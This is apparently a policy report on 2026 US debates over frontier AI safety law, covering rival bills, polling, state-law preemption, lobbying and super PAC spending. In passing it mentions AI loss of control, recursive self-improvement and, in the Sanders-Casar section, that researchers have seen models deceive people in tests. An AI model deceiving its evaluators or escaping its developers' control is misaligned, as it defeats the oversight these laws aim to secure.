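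The sponsors of narrow safety bills accept that some AI dangers need a federal law, but want it to cover little else. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, said Congress could put guardrails around the "more consequential threats" without hurting the United States in the AI race. The group includes Senator John Kennedy and Representatives Jay Obernolte, Nathaniel Moran and Mike Lawler. Lawler, of New York, introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act with Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat. The bill would direct the government's standards institute to publish guidelines for organizations that use AI agents, though Common Dreams points out that the guidelines would be voluntary.

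Some Republicans doubt that Congress can pass AI legislation. Rick Scott of Florida listed election security and the budget as things it had failed to finish, then asked, "So you think we're going to get AI done?"

### Democrats

Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, and Greg Casar of Texas, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, want to ban superintelligence. Sanders told reporters that if the leaders of AI companies admit they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them build more advanced systems. Casar argues that no other industry gets to set safety limits by its own tolerance for risk. Ro Khanna of California cosponsored their bill and plans another, which would prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal guardrails exist. Some people in the industry also endorsed the ban. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for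 himself, said that the "most likely outcome is an existential catastrophe for humanity" on the current path, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

Other Democrats want developers to test their models, open them to outside checks and report what goes wrong. Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act takes this approach. A framework from Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington would make developers promptly report loss of control over agents, failed safeguards and unsafe recursive self-improvement. Senator Mark Warner of Virginia wants the standards institute to lead the testing of models. Scott Wiener, who wrote several of California's AI laws and enters the House in January, supports independently verified safety standards and protection for whistleblowers. These proposals would let companies keep building while the government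 learns more, which Sanders considers too dangerous.

NPR reported in September that Democrats appeared ready to wait until they had a majority, though few said so publicly. Jeffries called for immediate action, and more than a hundred House Democrats asked Johnson to cancel the recess. But these statements do not show that Democrats were in a hurry to compromise, because a party can safely demand a vote it knows the speaker will refuse.

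Waiting made tactical sense for Democrats, who expected to win at least one house. Republican leaders would probably have insisted on overriding state laws, and Johnson could have blocked any bill he disliked, so Democrats probably lost little by waiting in 2026. Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, blamed the leadership for the lack of action, saying there was already enough support for a bill on guardrails and another on kill switches.

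### The Sanders-Casar and Hawley-Blumenthal bills

Sanders and Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, had introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act on 29 September 2025. Both bills would require federal officials to examine models before release, but they differ greatly on what happens in the meantime.

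| | Sanders-Casar | Hawley-Blumenthal |
|---|---|---|
| Training threshold | 10^25 operations or more | More than 10^26 operations |
| Superintelligence | Permanent ban on building or deploying it | No ban; the Energy Department develops options for preventing or managing it |
| Training of advanced models | Pause until a new Department of AI has its staff and rules | May continue |
| Release | Needs the department's approval | Allowed if the developer takes part in the testing program |
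| Maximum or minimum penalty | Up to 20 years in prison; forced dissolution of a company | Fine of at least $1 million a day |
| Expiry | None for the ban | Program ends after seven years unless Congress renews it |

The Sanders-Casar bill defines superintelligence in two ways, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). A system qualifies if it outperforms human thinking in most domains or tasks, or if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The definition in an earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, would also have covered systems that only match people across a broad range of tasks.

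The ban would be hard to apply because a developer may not know whether a system meets either definition until after training it. Most of the early effect would therefore come from the pause. The pause's threshold, which Stan takes from the sponsors' section-by-section summary, is a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's. By outside estimates, OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, which it released in March 2023, so the pause would cover systems well below the 2026 frontier.

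The pause would start immediately and last until the new department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. The Department of Homeland Security opened within months of its founding law, but it absorbed 22 existing agencies. A Department of AI would have to hire most of its experts from companies that pay far more. Anyone who wanted a longer pause could also extend it by delaying the department's funding or the confirmation of its secretary.

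After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would have to submit its plans before development and get approval before public release. The bill also covers "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive humans or modify the system's own functions. Researchers have already seen models deceive people in tests, so the bill, if read strictly, could apply to models now on sale.

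The sponsors compare the prison term to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. They also propose a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) describes as a legal action that forces a company to dissolve and permanently stop doing business. Dissolution would deter even a trillion-dollar company that might not be deterred by a fine.

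The bill directs the government to seek an international ban, but the American pause would not depend on one. The China argument is strongest against a unilateral halt like this. Even some people who share the sponsors' fears had reservations. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach".

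Hawley and Blumenthal's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025) would start by collecting evidence. The Energy Department would have 90 days to set up a testing program, including classified tests and attacks by expert teams. Developers would have to hand over a model's code, training data and weights on request. Within 360 days of enactment, the energy secretary would have to use the results to recommend a permanent oversight system to Congress. This is a fairly good answer to Johnson's objection that Congress does not yet understand AI well enough to regulate it.

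But a developer would only have to take part in the tests, and could still release a model that did terribly on them. The restriction on deployment also applies only when a model leaves the developer's custody, so a company could keep using a dangerous model internally, provided it took part in the program.

The bill defines a "loss-of-control scenario" much more broadly than usual. The definition includes any system that "behaves contrary to its instruction", which read literally would cover a chatbot that writes 600 words when someone asks for 500. The program would also collect data on how likely AI is to seriously erode civil liberties, competition and healthy labor markets. This mix of concerns suits Hawley's politics, but it could leave the testers with so much data that the dangerous cases are hard to find. The secretary could update the 10^26 threshold only with a joint resolution,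 which normally needs the president's signature.

The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee the day it was introduced, and LegisLetter's tracking page, *S. 2938*, lists no later action. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, put a similar program in a broader bill that also includes rules to protect children from chatbots and online platforms, according to a summary from her office.

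### Whether voters divide by party

Pew Research Center has repeatedly asked Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited. The share who were more concerned than excited rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023, and was 50% in 2025. Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit that studies technological competition, asked in 2025 whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, or develop AI as fast as possible even if that meant fewer rules.

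| Survey | Sample | Answer | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, November 2021 | 10,260 adults | More concerned than excited | 45% | 31% |
| Pew, June 2025 | 5,023 adults | More concerned than excited | 50% | 51% |
| Gallup, April and May 2025 | 3,128 adults | Keep the rules, even if AI develops more slowly | 79% | 88% |

AI was not a very partisan issue among voters in mid-2025. Republicans had been more worried about it than Democrats four years earlier, but Democrats had since become about as worried. Large majorities of both parties preferred having rules for AI to developing it quickly.

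Republicans and Democrats differed more on whether to trust the government. In another Pew question from 2025, 54% of Republicans but 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. The gap probably reflects who was president at least as much as any view about AI.

None of these questions measures support for a law on catastrophic risk. Someone who worries about AI in daily life may be thinking of scams or losing a job, and Gallup's question combined AI safety with data security. The surveys also predate the attack on Hugging Face and Trump's claim that the idea of an AI takeover is a hoax, so they cannot show whether his supporters now share that view.

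Voters may come to divide by party over AI, as they did over global warming. In the late 1990s Republicans and Democrats gave Gallup similar answers about whether global warming had begun. By 2008, after years of disagreement between party leaders, the gap was more than 30 points. AI may be different because Republican politicians are sending conflicting messages. Mike Rogers, a Trump ally and the Republican nominee for Senate in Michigan, said in September that Amodei's warning had convinced him that "we must slow down development".

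### Why majority support did not produce a law

A member of Congress who wants to be reelected cares less about how many voters support a rule than about how many would change their vote because of it. Political scientists use the term "salience" for how much weight voters give an issue when deciding how to vote.

Suppose a district has 300,000 voters, of whom 240,000 favor an AI safety law and 60,000 oppose it. If 1% of the supporters would switch to their representative because she voted for the law, and 5% of the opponents would leave her over it, she gains 2,400 votes and loses 3,000. She is better off voting against a law that 80% of her district wants. If 2% of the supporters would switch to her, she gains 4,800 votes and is better off voting for it. The figures are invented, but they show how a small rise in the share of supporters who vote on the issue can matter more than a large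 rise in support.

Until 2026, very few Americans considered AI a top issue. Gallup regularly asks people to name the country's most important problem in their own words, and through 2025 about 1% or fewer named anything to do with advancing technology. In mid-September 2026, more than three years after the first extinction statement, Kennedy said, "AI is becoming an issue, particularly in the last few days."

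The AI issues that did attract attention were mostly ones that affect people's everyday lives. A data center can raise local electricity bills, use a town's water and make noise all night, and residents know which council approved it. Parents can picture a chatbot harming their child, and workers can picture losing their job. It is much harder to picture a model escaping its developer's control, and a politician who prevents that will have no visible result to show voters.

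Experiments suggest that publicity about catastrophe does not easily change these priorities. In a study published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, showed headlines about existential risk from AI to some of their 10,800 American and British participants. The headlines increased concern about existential risk, but participants remained more worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation.

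Politicians have tried to use the more popular issues to advance the less popular one. In March 2026 Sanders introduced a bill to stop construction of new data centers until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI's dangers (U.S. Congress, 2026). The bill would have given people angry about a local data center a reason to want national AI legislation, and the companies a reason to want it quickly.

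But popular concern does not guarantee a law either. Protecting children online has support in both parties, yet a bipartisan bill to do so has repeatedly stalled.

### What the November 2026 vote shows

AI mattered more in the 2026 election than in any before it. Crowell & Moring cite an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centers a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. Lau and colleagues cite what appears to be the same result, which they attribute to NBC, and write that voters seem to have given lawmakers a mandate to address AI policy.

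That may be fair for AI policy in general, but the poll does not show a mandate on frontier risk. The question combined AI with data centers, so a voter angry about an electricity bill and a voter afraid of extinction would give the same answer. If 56% chose "crucial or major", the share thinking of catastrophe could be anything from zero to 56%. The answer also does not show whether voters were for or against AI and data centers, since a construction worker who wanted more data centers in his county could truthfully call them a major factor. And because voters can have several major factors, the figure does not show that AI mattered more to them than prices or Trump.

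The Michigan Senate race is another reason for caution. Abdul El-Sayed, the Democrat who won it, wants to ban superintelligence and recursive self-improvement. But Rogers, his Republican opponent, had also called for a slowdown, so voters who wanted one could find some support in either party. The president's party has lost House seats in nearly every midterm since the Second World War, so Democrats would probably have gained seats in 2026 without any AI warnings.

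Voters also passed more than 40 measures restricting data centers, by Crowell & Moring's count. That total is approximate because it depends on whether one counts zoning changes, limits on tax breaks and advisory votes along with outright bans. Opposition was probably already strong in the communities that held these votes.

Even a confirmed count would have little bearing on frontier risk. A zoning rule can keep a data center out of one county, but the developer can build it in another and train the same model there. Someone who voted for such a rule might support the FRONTIER Act, oppose it or never have heard of it. Some candidates did link data centers with frontier risk. William Lawrence, who won a House seat in Michigan, campaigned mainly against local data centers and also called for a pause on AI development.

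A poll could separate these motives by asking voters about data centers, jobs, children and catastrophic risk separately, then asking which issue had changed their vote. Until someone runs such a poll, new members of Congress can claim that voters want action on AI, but not that they prefer a ban, an audit or a reporting duty.

### The House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus

In September a bipartisan group of ten House members asked their leaders to speed up pending bills on AI oversight, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. In November lawmakers from both parties launched a larger, more permanent group, the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. Its co-chairs are Beyer, Moran and George Whitesides, a California Democrat. More than two dozen members had joined by the start of December.

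The members want to reduce AI's dangers without giving up American leadership, and they plan to help write and advance bills. When an AI system malfunctions or an attacker compromises one, they intend to quickly find out what happened through their contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies, then advise Congress on what to do. This could be useful because Congress has few technical advisers of its own, and committees often need weeks to arrange a hearing.

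However, a caucus is an informal group of members with no power to approve bills or issue subpoenas. The House already had an AI caucus, which Beyer helped lead, and it did not produce a frontier safety law. The new one could still help Trahan and Obernolte agree on a text, or identify Republicans willing to defy Trump on a vote. When it investigates an incident, it will depend on what the company chooses to tell it. If the company refuses to cooperate, members will have to ask a committee chair to issue a subpoena.

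## The dispute over whether federal law should override state law

Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte agreed in July 2026 on audits, incident reports and emergency powers for frontier models. By November they no longer agreed on whether states could require more. Preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, can take two forms. A federal floor allows states to set stricter rules, as many do with the minimum wage, while a federal ceiling prohibits stricter rules.

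The dispute over whether states can regulate AI has delayed agreement on what to regulate, because each side's support for a federal law depends on what happens to state laws. Many Republicans and technology companies would accept federal requirements mainly in exchange for an end to state ones. Many Democrats and state officials don't want to give up existing state laws for a federal law that may turn out to be weak.

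The duties themselves are less divisive. Representative Sam Liccardo told Saxena that both large developers and safety advocates already supported disclosure and outside audits. But people who like a bill's duties may still oppose the bill. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the June draft of the Great American AI Act the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but judged it worse than nothing as written because it would override so much state law.

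### The state laws at stake

| Law | Main duties | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and risk disclosures for new models; report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days; protect whistleblowers | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework; register with the state; report safety incidents within 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Broadly similar disclosure and incident-reporting duties | 1 January 2027 by default |

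Illinois laws that pass by the end of May take effect the following January unless they name another date. All three laws closely resemble one another and put their heaviest duties on the largest developers. The June draft's duties largely mirrored theirs, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

Center Forward (2026) lists whistleblower protections alongside the disclosure and reporting duties in California's SB 53. The protections cover employees of the AI developers. At the start of December 2026, SB 53 was the only one of the three laws whose main duties had taken effect.

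### Five attempts to override state law

House Republicans put a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws into the 2025 budget bill. The bill needed only a simple majority in the Senate, so the ban could have become law without Democratic votes. But the bill's provisions had to concern money, so Senator Ted Cruz's version threatened the federal funding of states that enforced such laws. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 for an amendment by Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, that removed the ban.

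The vote left state law unchanged. It also makes opposition to preemption look firmer than it was, since even Cruz voted for the removal once he had lost. Butler (2025) recalls in *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist* that by September Cruz was saying the idea was "not at all dead".

In November 2025 Trump declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" for AI. Republican lawmakers were again circulating language to stop states from enforcing their AI laws, according to Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that they tried to attach preemption to the yearly defense bill and failed again.

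Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025, directing the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also directed the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws, and it made states with such laws ineligible for part of a $42.5 billion federal broadband program. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, threatened to sue over the order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

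An executive order can direct federal lawyers to challenge a state law in court and can put the state's funding in doubt, but it cannot cancel the law. Colorado shows how such pressure might work. In 2024 the state passed an AI law aimed mainly at discrimination by automated systems, and both xAI and the Justice Department sued over it. Colorado replaced the law before any court ruled. Governor Jared Polis signed the new version, which relies on notices to the public, on 14 May 2026. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, said the new version dropped "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Polis had expressed doubts about the old law when he signed it, so the lawsuits were probably not the only reason for the change.

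On 20 March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework that asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Its main protections concerned children, energy costs, scams and unauthorized digital copies of people (Lennett, 2026, *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*). The framework opposed creating a federal body to regulate AI broadly. States would have kept their general laws, their zoning rules and control over their own use of AI. The framework itself changed no law, and it offered safety advocates very little in exchange for giving up the state frontier laws.

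The Federal Trade Commission voted 2 to 0 on 1 July 2026 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement that a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. EPIC replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law. Even a final statement would be only the agency's opinion, which judges need not follow after *Loper Bright*. The theory also fits SB 53 poorly, since requiring a company to report an incident accurately hardly conflicts with a federal ban on deceiving customers.

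None of these five moves had displaced a state frontier law by early December 2026.

### The White House and Utah's HB 286

Federal officials can also press a state legislature directly. In early 2026 Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah and a former sales manager at Google, sponsored HB 286, the AI Transparency Act. It would have applied to anyone training a model with more than 10^26 operations, with the heaviest duties falling on developers with yearly revenue of $500 million or more. These companies would have had to publish a safety plan and report safety incidents to a state office within 15 days. The developer of a chatbot with a million monthly users would also have needed a child protection plan if minors could foreseeably reach it. Whistleblowers would have gained a right to sue.

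HB 286 cleared a House committee without dissent. On 12 February the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs wrote to Kirk Cullimore Jr., the Republican majority leader of the Utah Senate, that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "an unfixable bill", as quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill then died in the Senate. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, says that Fiefia withdrew it. The two accounts are compatible if he saw that it could not pass.

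The letter had no legal force, but it probably mattered because Republican legislators had to weigh a modest disclosure bill against a quarrel with a Republican president. The word "unfixable" also suggests that the White House objected to having a state frontier law at all, because officials who disliked only the deadline or the revenue threshold could have asked for a change.

On 23 June, Fiefia challenged a sitting Republican state senator, Dan McCay, in a primary and won with 69.5% of the vote. Nothing shows that AI decided the race, but other Republican legislators can see that defying the White House on AI did not prevent him from winning the nomination. He plans to reintroduce the bill in 2027.

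### What Section 9(b) would do

The June draft of the Great American AI Act would have barred states for three years from regulating AI model development. Trahan's office said the draft would preempt a California law on training-data summaries and parts of another on watermarking, and "federalize" the three frontier laws. More than 200 state legislators (104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent) asked Congress to remove the provision, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026).

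The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, is narrower. Under Section 9(b), no state could adopt or enforce a rule that "imposes new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in three areas:

- disclosure of catastrophic risks, including how a developer manages them and how its models did in tests;
- outside audits and verification, including any certificate or approval that a developer needs before releasing a model;
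- reports to government about safety incidents, such as stolen model weights or loss of control.

States could still enforce laws that do not target AI developers, regulate the businesses and people who use AI, protect minors and set rules for their own purchases. In Utah's case, the ban would cover the public safety plan and incident reports, but the child protection plan would probably survive. The whistleblowers' right to sue might also survive, because none of the three areas explicitly covers it. State attorneys general could also opt in to receive federal audit reports and sue for the federal penalties, although a suit by the US attorney general over the same violations would take precedence.

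*The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) does not define "new", so a court would have to decide which state duties it blocks. If the word means duties that states create after the federal law, SB 53 would survive. But the clause also forbids states to "enforce" such duties, and Trahan's office says in its summary that the clause is aimed at SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315.

The ban also protects anyone who builds or owns an AI model, while the federal duties that replace state law apply only to models trained with at least 10^26 operations. A company that trained a biology model with 10^25 operations would have no duty under the bill to report the theft of the model's weights, and no state could pass an AI law requiring it to. The June freeze would have ended after three years, whereas Section 9 has no expiry date.

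Section 9 has no delayed start, so California would apparently lose the power to enforce its own requirement upon enactment, while large developers would have about a year after that to publish their federal frameworks. Congress could easily fix this by keeping each state duty in force until the matching federal one begins.

Trahan's outline of 19 November would instead make the federal act a minimum standard, overriding weaker state laws but leaving more protective ones in force. That would solve most of these problems, but someone would have to decide which law is "more protective". For example, a state might require incident reports within 24 hours, but only from companies earning more than $500 million a year. Its deadline would be stricter than the FRONTIER Act's 72 hours, but it would cover fewer companies. If a court compared the laws rule by rule, the state deadline would apply to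 large companies and the federal one to the other companies the act covers. If it compared them as a whole, neither would be clearly more protective.

### Fifty rulebooks or the only safeguard

The best argument for a ceiling is that a developer trains a model once and offers it everywhere. A California rule about training therefore affects people in Texas, who can't vote for California's legislators. States can also make conflicting demands. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, points to online safety laws that require companies to check users' ages while limiting the personal information they may collect to do so. He told the panel Keith covered that such differences cost small businesses most and might lead some services to leave a state.

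CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated in November 2025 that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this, or 94%, is extra tax revenue that he expects from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast notes that the estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. If preemption raised tax revenue by only half as much as he assumes, the saving would fall to about $320 billion.

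The estimate also concerns state AI laws in general. By Wagener's count, states enacted 131 of them in 2025, on all kinds of subjects, while only three states have frontier laws. Those frontier laws mainly burden a handful of very large companies and require similar documents from them. The cost argument is therefore much stronger against conflicting rules for every business that uses AI than against SB 53.

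EPIC's director, Alan Butler, argues that states have led on technology policy because Congress has not acted, and that there is no evidence that AI companies cannot comply with existing state laws. His argument is strong for frontier safety, because if a federal ceiling had replaced SB 53 in 2026 without adding duties of its own, no American law would have required a developer to publish a plan for catastrophic risk. State legislators also worry about the wording of a preemption clause, and warned in a June letter that the industry would "almost certainly weaponize" it in court.

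Butler wants Congress to match the strongest state protections rather than permanently leave each state with its own rules. He would let courts resolve direct conflicts between state and federal law. Blackburn's draft bill, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, would also preempt state laws only where they conflict with it, according to Mondaq.

States are poorly placed to deal with some of the danger because they cannot negotiate with China and have no classified testing program. Fiefia thinks the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines and leave children's safety, deepfakes and fraud to the states. But he objects to a three-year freeze because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

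### Why nobody accepts the other side's deal

Congress has roughly four options. It can pass no law. It can pass a weak ceiling, which replaces state frontier laws with lighter duties, or a strong ceiling, which replaces them with audits, outside verification and emergency powers. Or it can pass a floor, which imposes the same duties as the strong ceiling but lets states add to them.

The author inferred the rankings in this table from the groups' public positions, since none of the groups has published a ranking. The author also assumes that each group would block any outcome it likes less than having no federal law.

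| Outcome | Developers | Safety groups | State officials | Who would block it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No federal law | 3rd | 3rd | 2nd | Nobody needs to |
| Weak ceiling | 1st | 4th | 4th | Safety groups and state officials |
| Strong ceiling | 2nd | 2nd | 3rd | State officials |
| Floor | 4th | 1st | 1st | Developers |

Each possible federal law has at least one opponent who prefers the status quo, so none passes, although the status quo is nobody's first choice. Developers and safety groups would both choose a strong federal standard over the status quo, even if states could not exceed that standard, but state officials would lose power under it.

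Some of these rankings are uncertain. Bullock's verdict on the June draft suggests that safety groups would prefer no law to even a strong ceiling if it overrode too much state law. Developers also differ, since Amodei opposes broad preemption. The groups can block a bill only through members of Congress or the president. The 98 Republicans who signed the state legislators' letter may influence Republican senators whom Democrats could not persuade.

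Developers' view of a floor should depend on what states would do without one. Suppose that complying with a state frontier law costs a developer $10 million a year, and complying with a strong federal law costs $40 million. With three state laws and no federal one, the developer pays $30 million, so even a ceiling, at $40 million, would cost it more. If ten states pass laws, it pays $100 million. A floor would then be cheaper than no federal law if at most five of the ten states kept stricter rules of their own. The real costs are unknown, but a developer that expects many more state laws has a reason to accept a floor if a strong federal law would satisfy most states.

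More state laws are likely. Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November, and Lau and colleagues expect that states may move faster than Congress. Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a think tank that favors preemption, said in May that each new state law makes preemption harder (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands*, 2026). The industry's need for a federal law is therefore growing while its chance of getting one that bars stricter state laws shrinks. In June, Jung argued in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (2026) that preemption could not succeed without a compromise between the parties, even though all three branches of the federal government were involved.

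From January, a Democratic House can pass a bill that sets a floor. Developers would then hope for the Senate's 60-vote rule or Trump, whose framework asks for something close to a ceiling, to stop it. Republicans who defend state authority may find a floor easier to support than the July bill. More state officials might also accept a ceiling if it covered only frontier developers, took effect at the same time as the federal duties and expired after a few years. At the panel on 1 December, Schruers expected some federal movement but doubted that a law would be comprehensive. Neither Butler nor Fiefia expected Congress to enact a comprehensive AI law within a year.

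## Lobbying, campaign money and the companies that ask for regulation

OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia each spent more on federal lobbying in the summer of 2026 than in any earlier quarter, and Congress still passed no frontier safety law. There are two reasons to doubt that the money stopped one. OpenAI and Anthropic say they want such a law, and OpenAI repeated its request for mandatory national rules on 9 September. The industry also repeatedly failed to get the federal preemption of state AI laws that many of its members had sought.

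### Four ways money can work

Paid lobbying mainly buys access. In a 2016 experiment, the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman had an activist group ask 191 congressional offices for meetings. The group told randomly chosen offices that the attendees were donors, and told the others only that the attendees were constituents. Attendees identified as donors met members of Congress or senior staff three to four times as often. The experiment did not test whether the meetings changed any votes. Showing that they did would require finding officials who changed position after meeting a lobbyist while similar officials who had no meeting did not.

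Companies also supply legislators with expertise and draft text, and the best evidence of this comes from comparing bills with what companies proposed. In 2013 The New York Times found that more than 70 of the 85 lines in a House bill on financial derivatives reflected recommendations from Citigroup. A close match does not prove that the company got its way against the public interest, since a legislator may copy a sentence because it is right. But Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, so members often can't tell whether the text a company offers is right.

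Election spending can change who holds office. Evidence of an effect would be that the candidates a group supports do better than similar candidates without its help. In 2018 Kalla and Broockman combined 49 field experiments and found that campaign contact and advertising had, on average, almost no persuasive effect in general elections. Voters are easier to persuade in primaries, where they can't rely on party labels.

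The threat of campaign spending can influence legislators even if no money is spent. Evidence of this would be legislators dropping or softening a bill after a threat while retiring colleagues keep supporting it. This form of influence is the hardest to study because a bill that legislators are afraid to introduce leaves no record.

### What the companies spent on lobbying

| Company | 2025 | January to September 2026 |
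|---|---|---|
| Meta | $26.29 million | About $19 million |
| Alphabet, including Google | $16.62 million | $5.3 million from April to June alone |
| Nvidia | $4.95 million | $6.04 million, on a different count |
| OpenAI | $2.99 million | $3.75 million |
| Anthropic | $1.27 million from January to June | $5.64 million |
| Andreessen Horowitz | $1.44 million from January to June | Not in Issue One's count |

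Most of the full-year figures come from *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories*, an analysis of federal disclosures by Issue One, a nonprofit that tracks money in politics. The half-year figures for Anthropic and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz come from Axios' *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying spending as more industries shell out* (2025). Meta's 2026 total is the sum of $7.1 million from Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026), nearly $6 million from Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026), and $5.9 million from Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

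Nvidia's two figures are not comparable. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) gives the $6.04 million, but puts the company's 2025 spending at $6 million, about $1 million more than Issue One does. Totals for the third quarter also conflict. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, by the government watchdog POGO, puts combined spending by OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million, while the companies' own filings add up to $5.79 million. Infobae attributes the gap to accounting, because Nvidia uses a tax-law definition of lobbying and the other two use the definition in the lobbying statute. The different definitions make the companies hard to compare, but they do not explain how the same filings could produce two totals. POGO may have added payments that outside lobbying firms reported separately.

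Lobbying spending grew quickly from almost nothing. Anthropic, which had just registered to lobby, spent at least $50,000 in the third quarter of 2023, and Andreessen Horowitz spent $120,000, according to Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023). By the second quarter of 2026, Issue One counted 324 lobbyists working for Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, or about three for every five members of Congress.

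Lobbying filings list the subjects a company raised and the chambers or agencies it contacted, but not which members of Congress it met, how much it spent on each bill or which side it took. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) also warns that a declared expense does not show that a company obtained favorable treatment. Anthropic's spending rose more than fourfold between the first quarters of 2025 and 2026, but the subjects it listed included military procurement and supply chain risk. It was in a dispute with the Pentagon at the time, so much of the increase may have been unrelated to safety rules. Andreessen Horowitz's filings cover cryptocurrency and tax as well as AI, according to Axios' *Meta outspends other tech giants in Q1 2025 lobbying* (2025).

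A chief executive's phone call to the president usually does not appear in lobbying filings, because the law counts people as lobbyists only if they spend at least a fifth of their time for a client on lobbying. The calls that preceded the change to Trump's order in May 2026 therefore probably do not appear there.

Lobbying totals can be a poor measure of influence. In 2025 Nvidia spent less than a fifth of what Meta did on lobbying, yet it helped remove the Gain AI Act from the defense bill and won permission to sell H200 chips to China. Its chief executive could talk directly to Trump. A company seeking an executive decision has to persuade one person, rather than the majorities in both houses, usually including 60 senators, needed to pass a statute.

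### The rival super PACs

Super PACs are political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. The largest pro-industry one, Leading the Future, started in August 2025. Its main donors are Andreessen Horowitz, the firm's two founders, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna. It wants one national framework for AI instead of differing state laws. Its network includes a Democratic arm, Think Big, a Republican arm, American Mission, and a nonprofit, Build American AI, which does not have to name its donors.

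Leading the Future said it raised $125 million in 2025, a figure that covers its whole network. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that the election filing for the group's main committee showed $50.3 million.

Meta set up its own political committees. *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025) describes two, including the American Technology Excellence Project, which pledged "tens of millions" for state candidates friendly to AI. This money affects Congress only indirectly. If fewer states pass strict laws, the companies have less need for a federal law to replace them.

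On the other side, Public First Action supports candidates who want more government oversight of AI. It had raised $80 million before the general election, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. It is a nonprofit that works partly through affiliated super PACs, so it too can keep some donors private.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
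|---|---|---|
| Spent on the 2026 elections | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Congressional candidates supported | 48 | 17 |
| Of those, elected | 41 | 10 |

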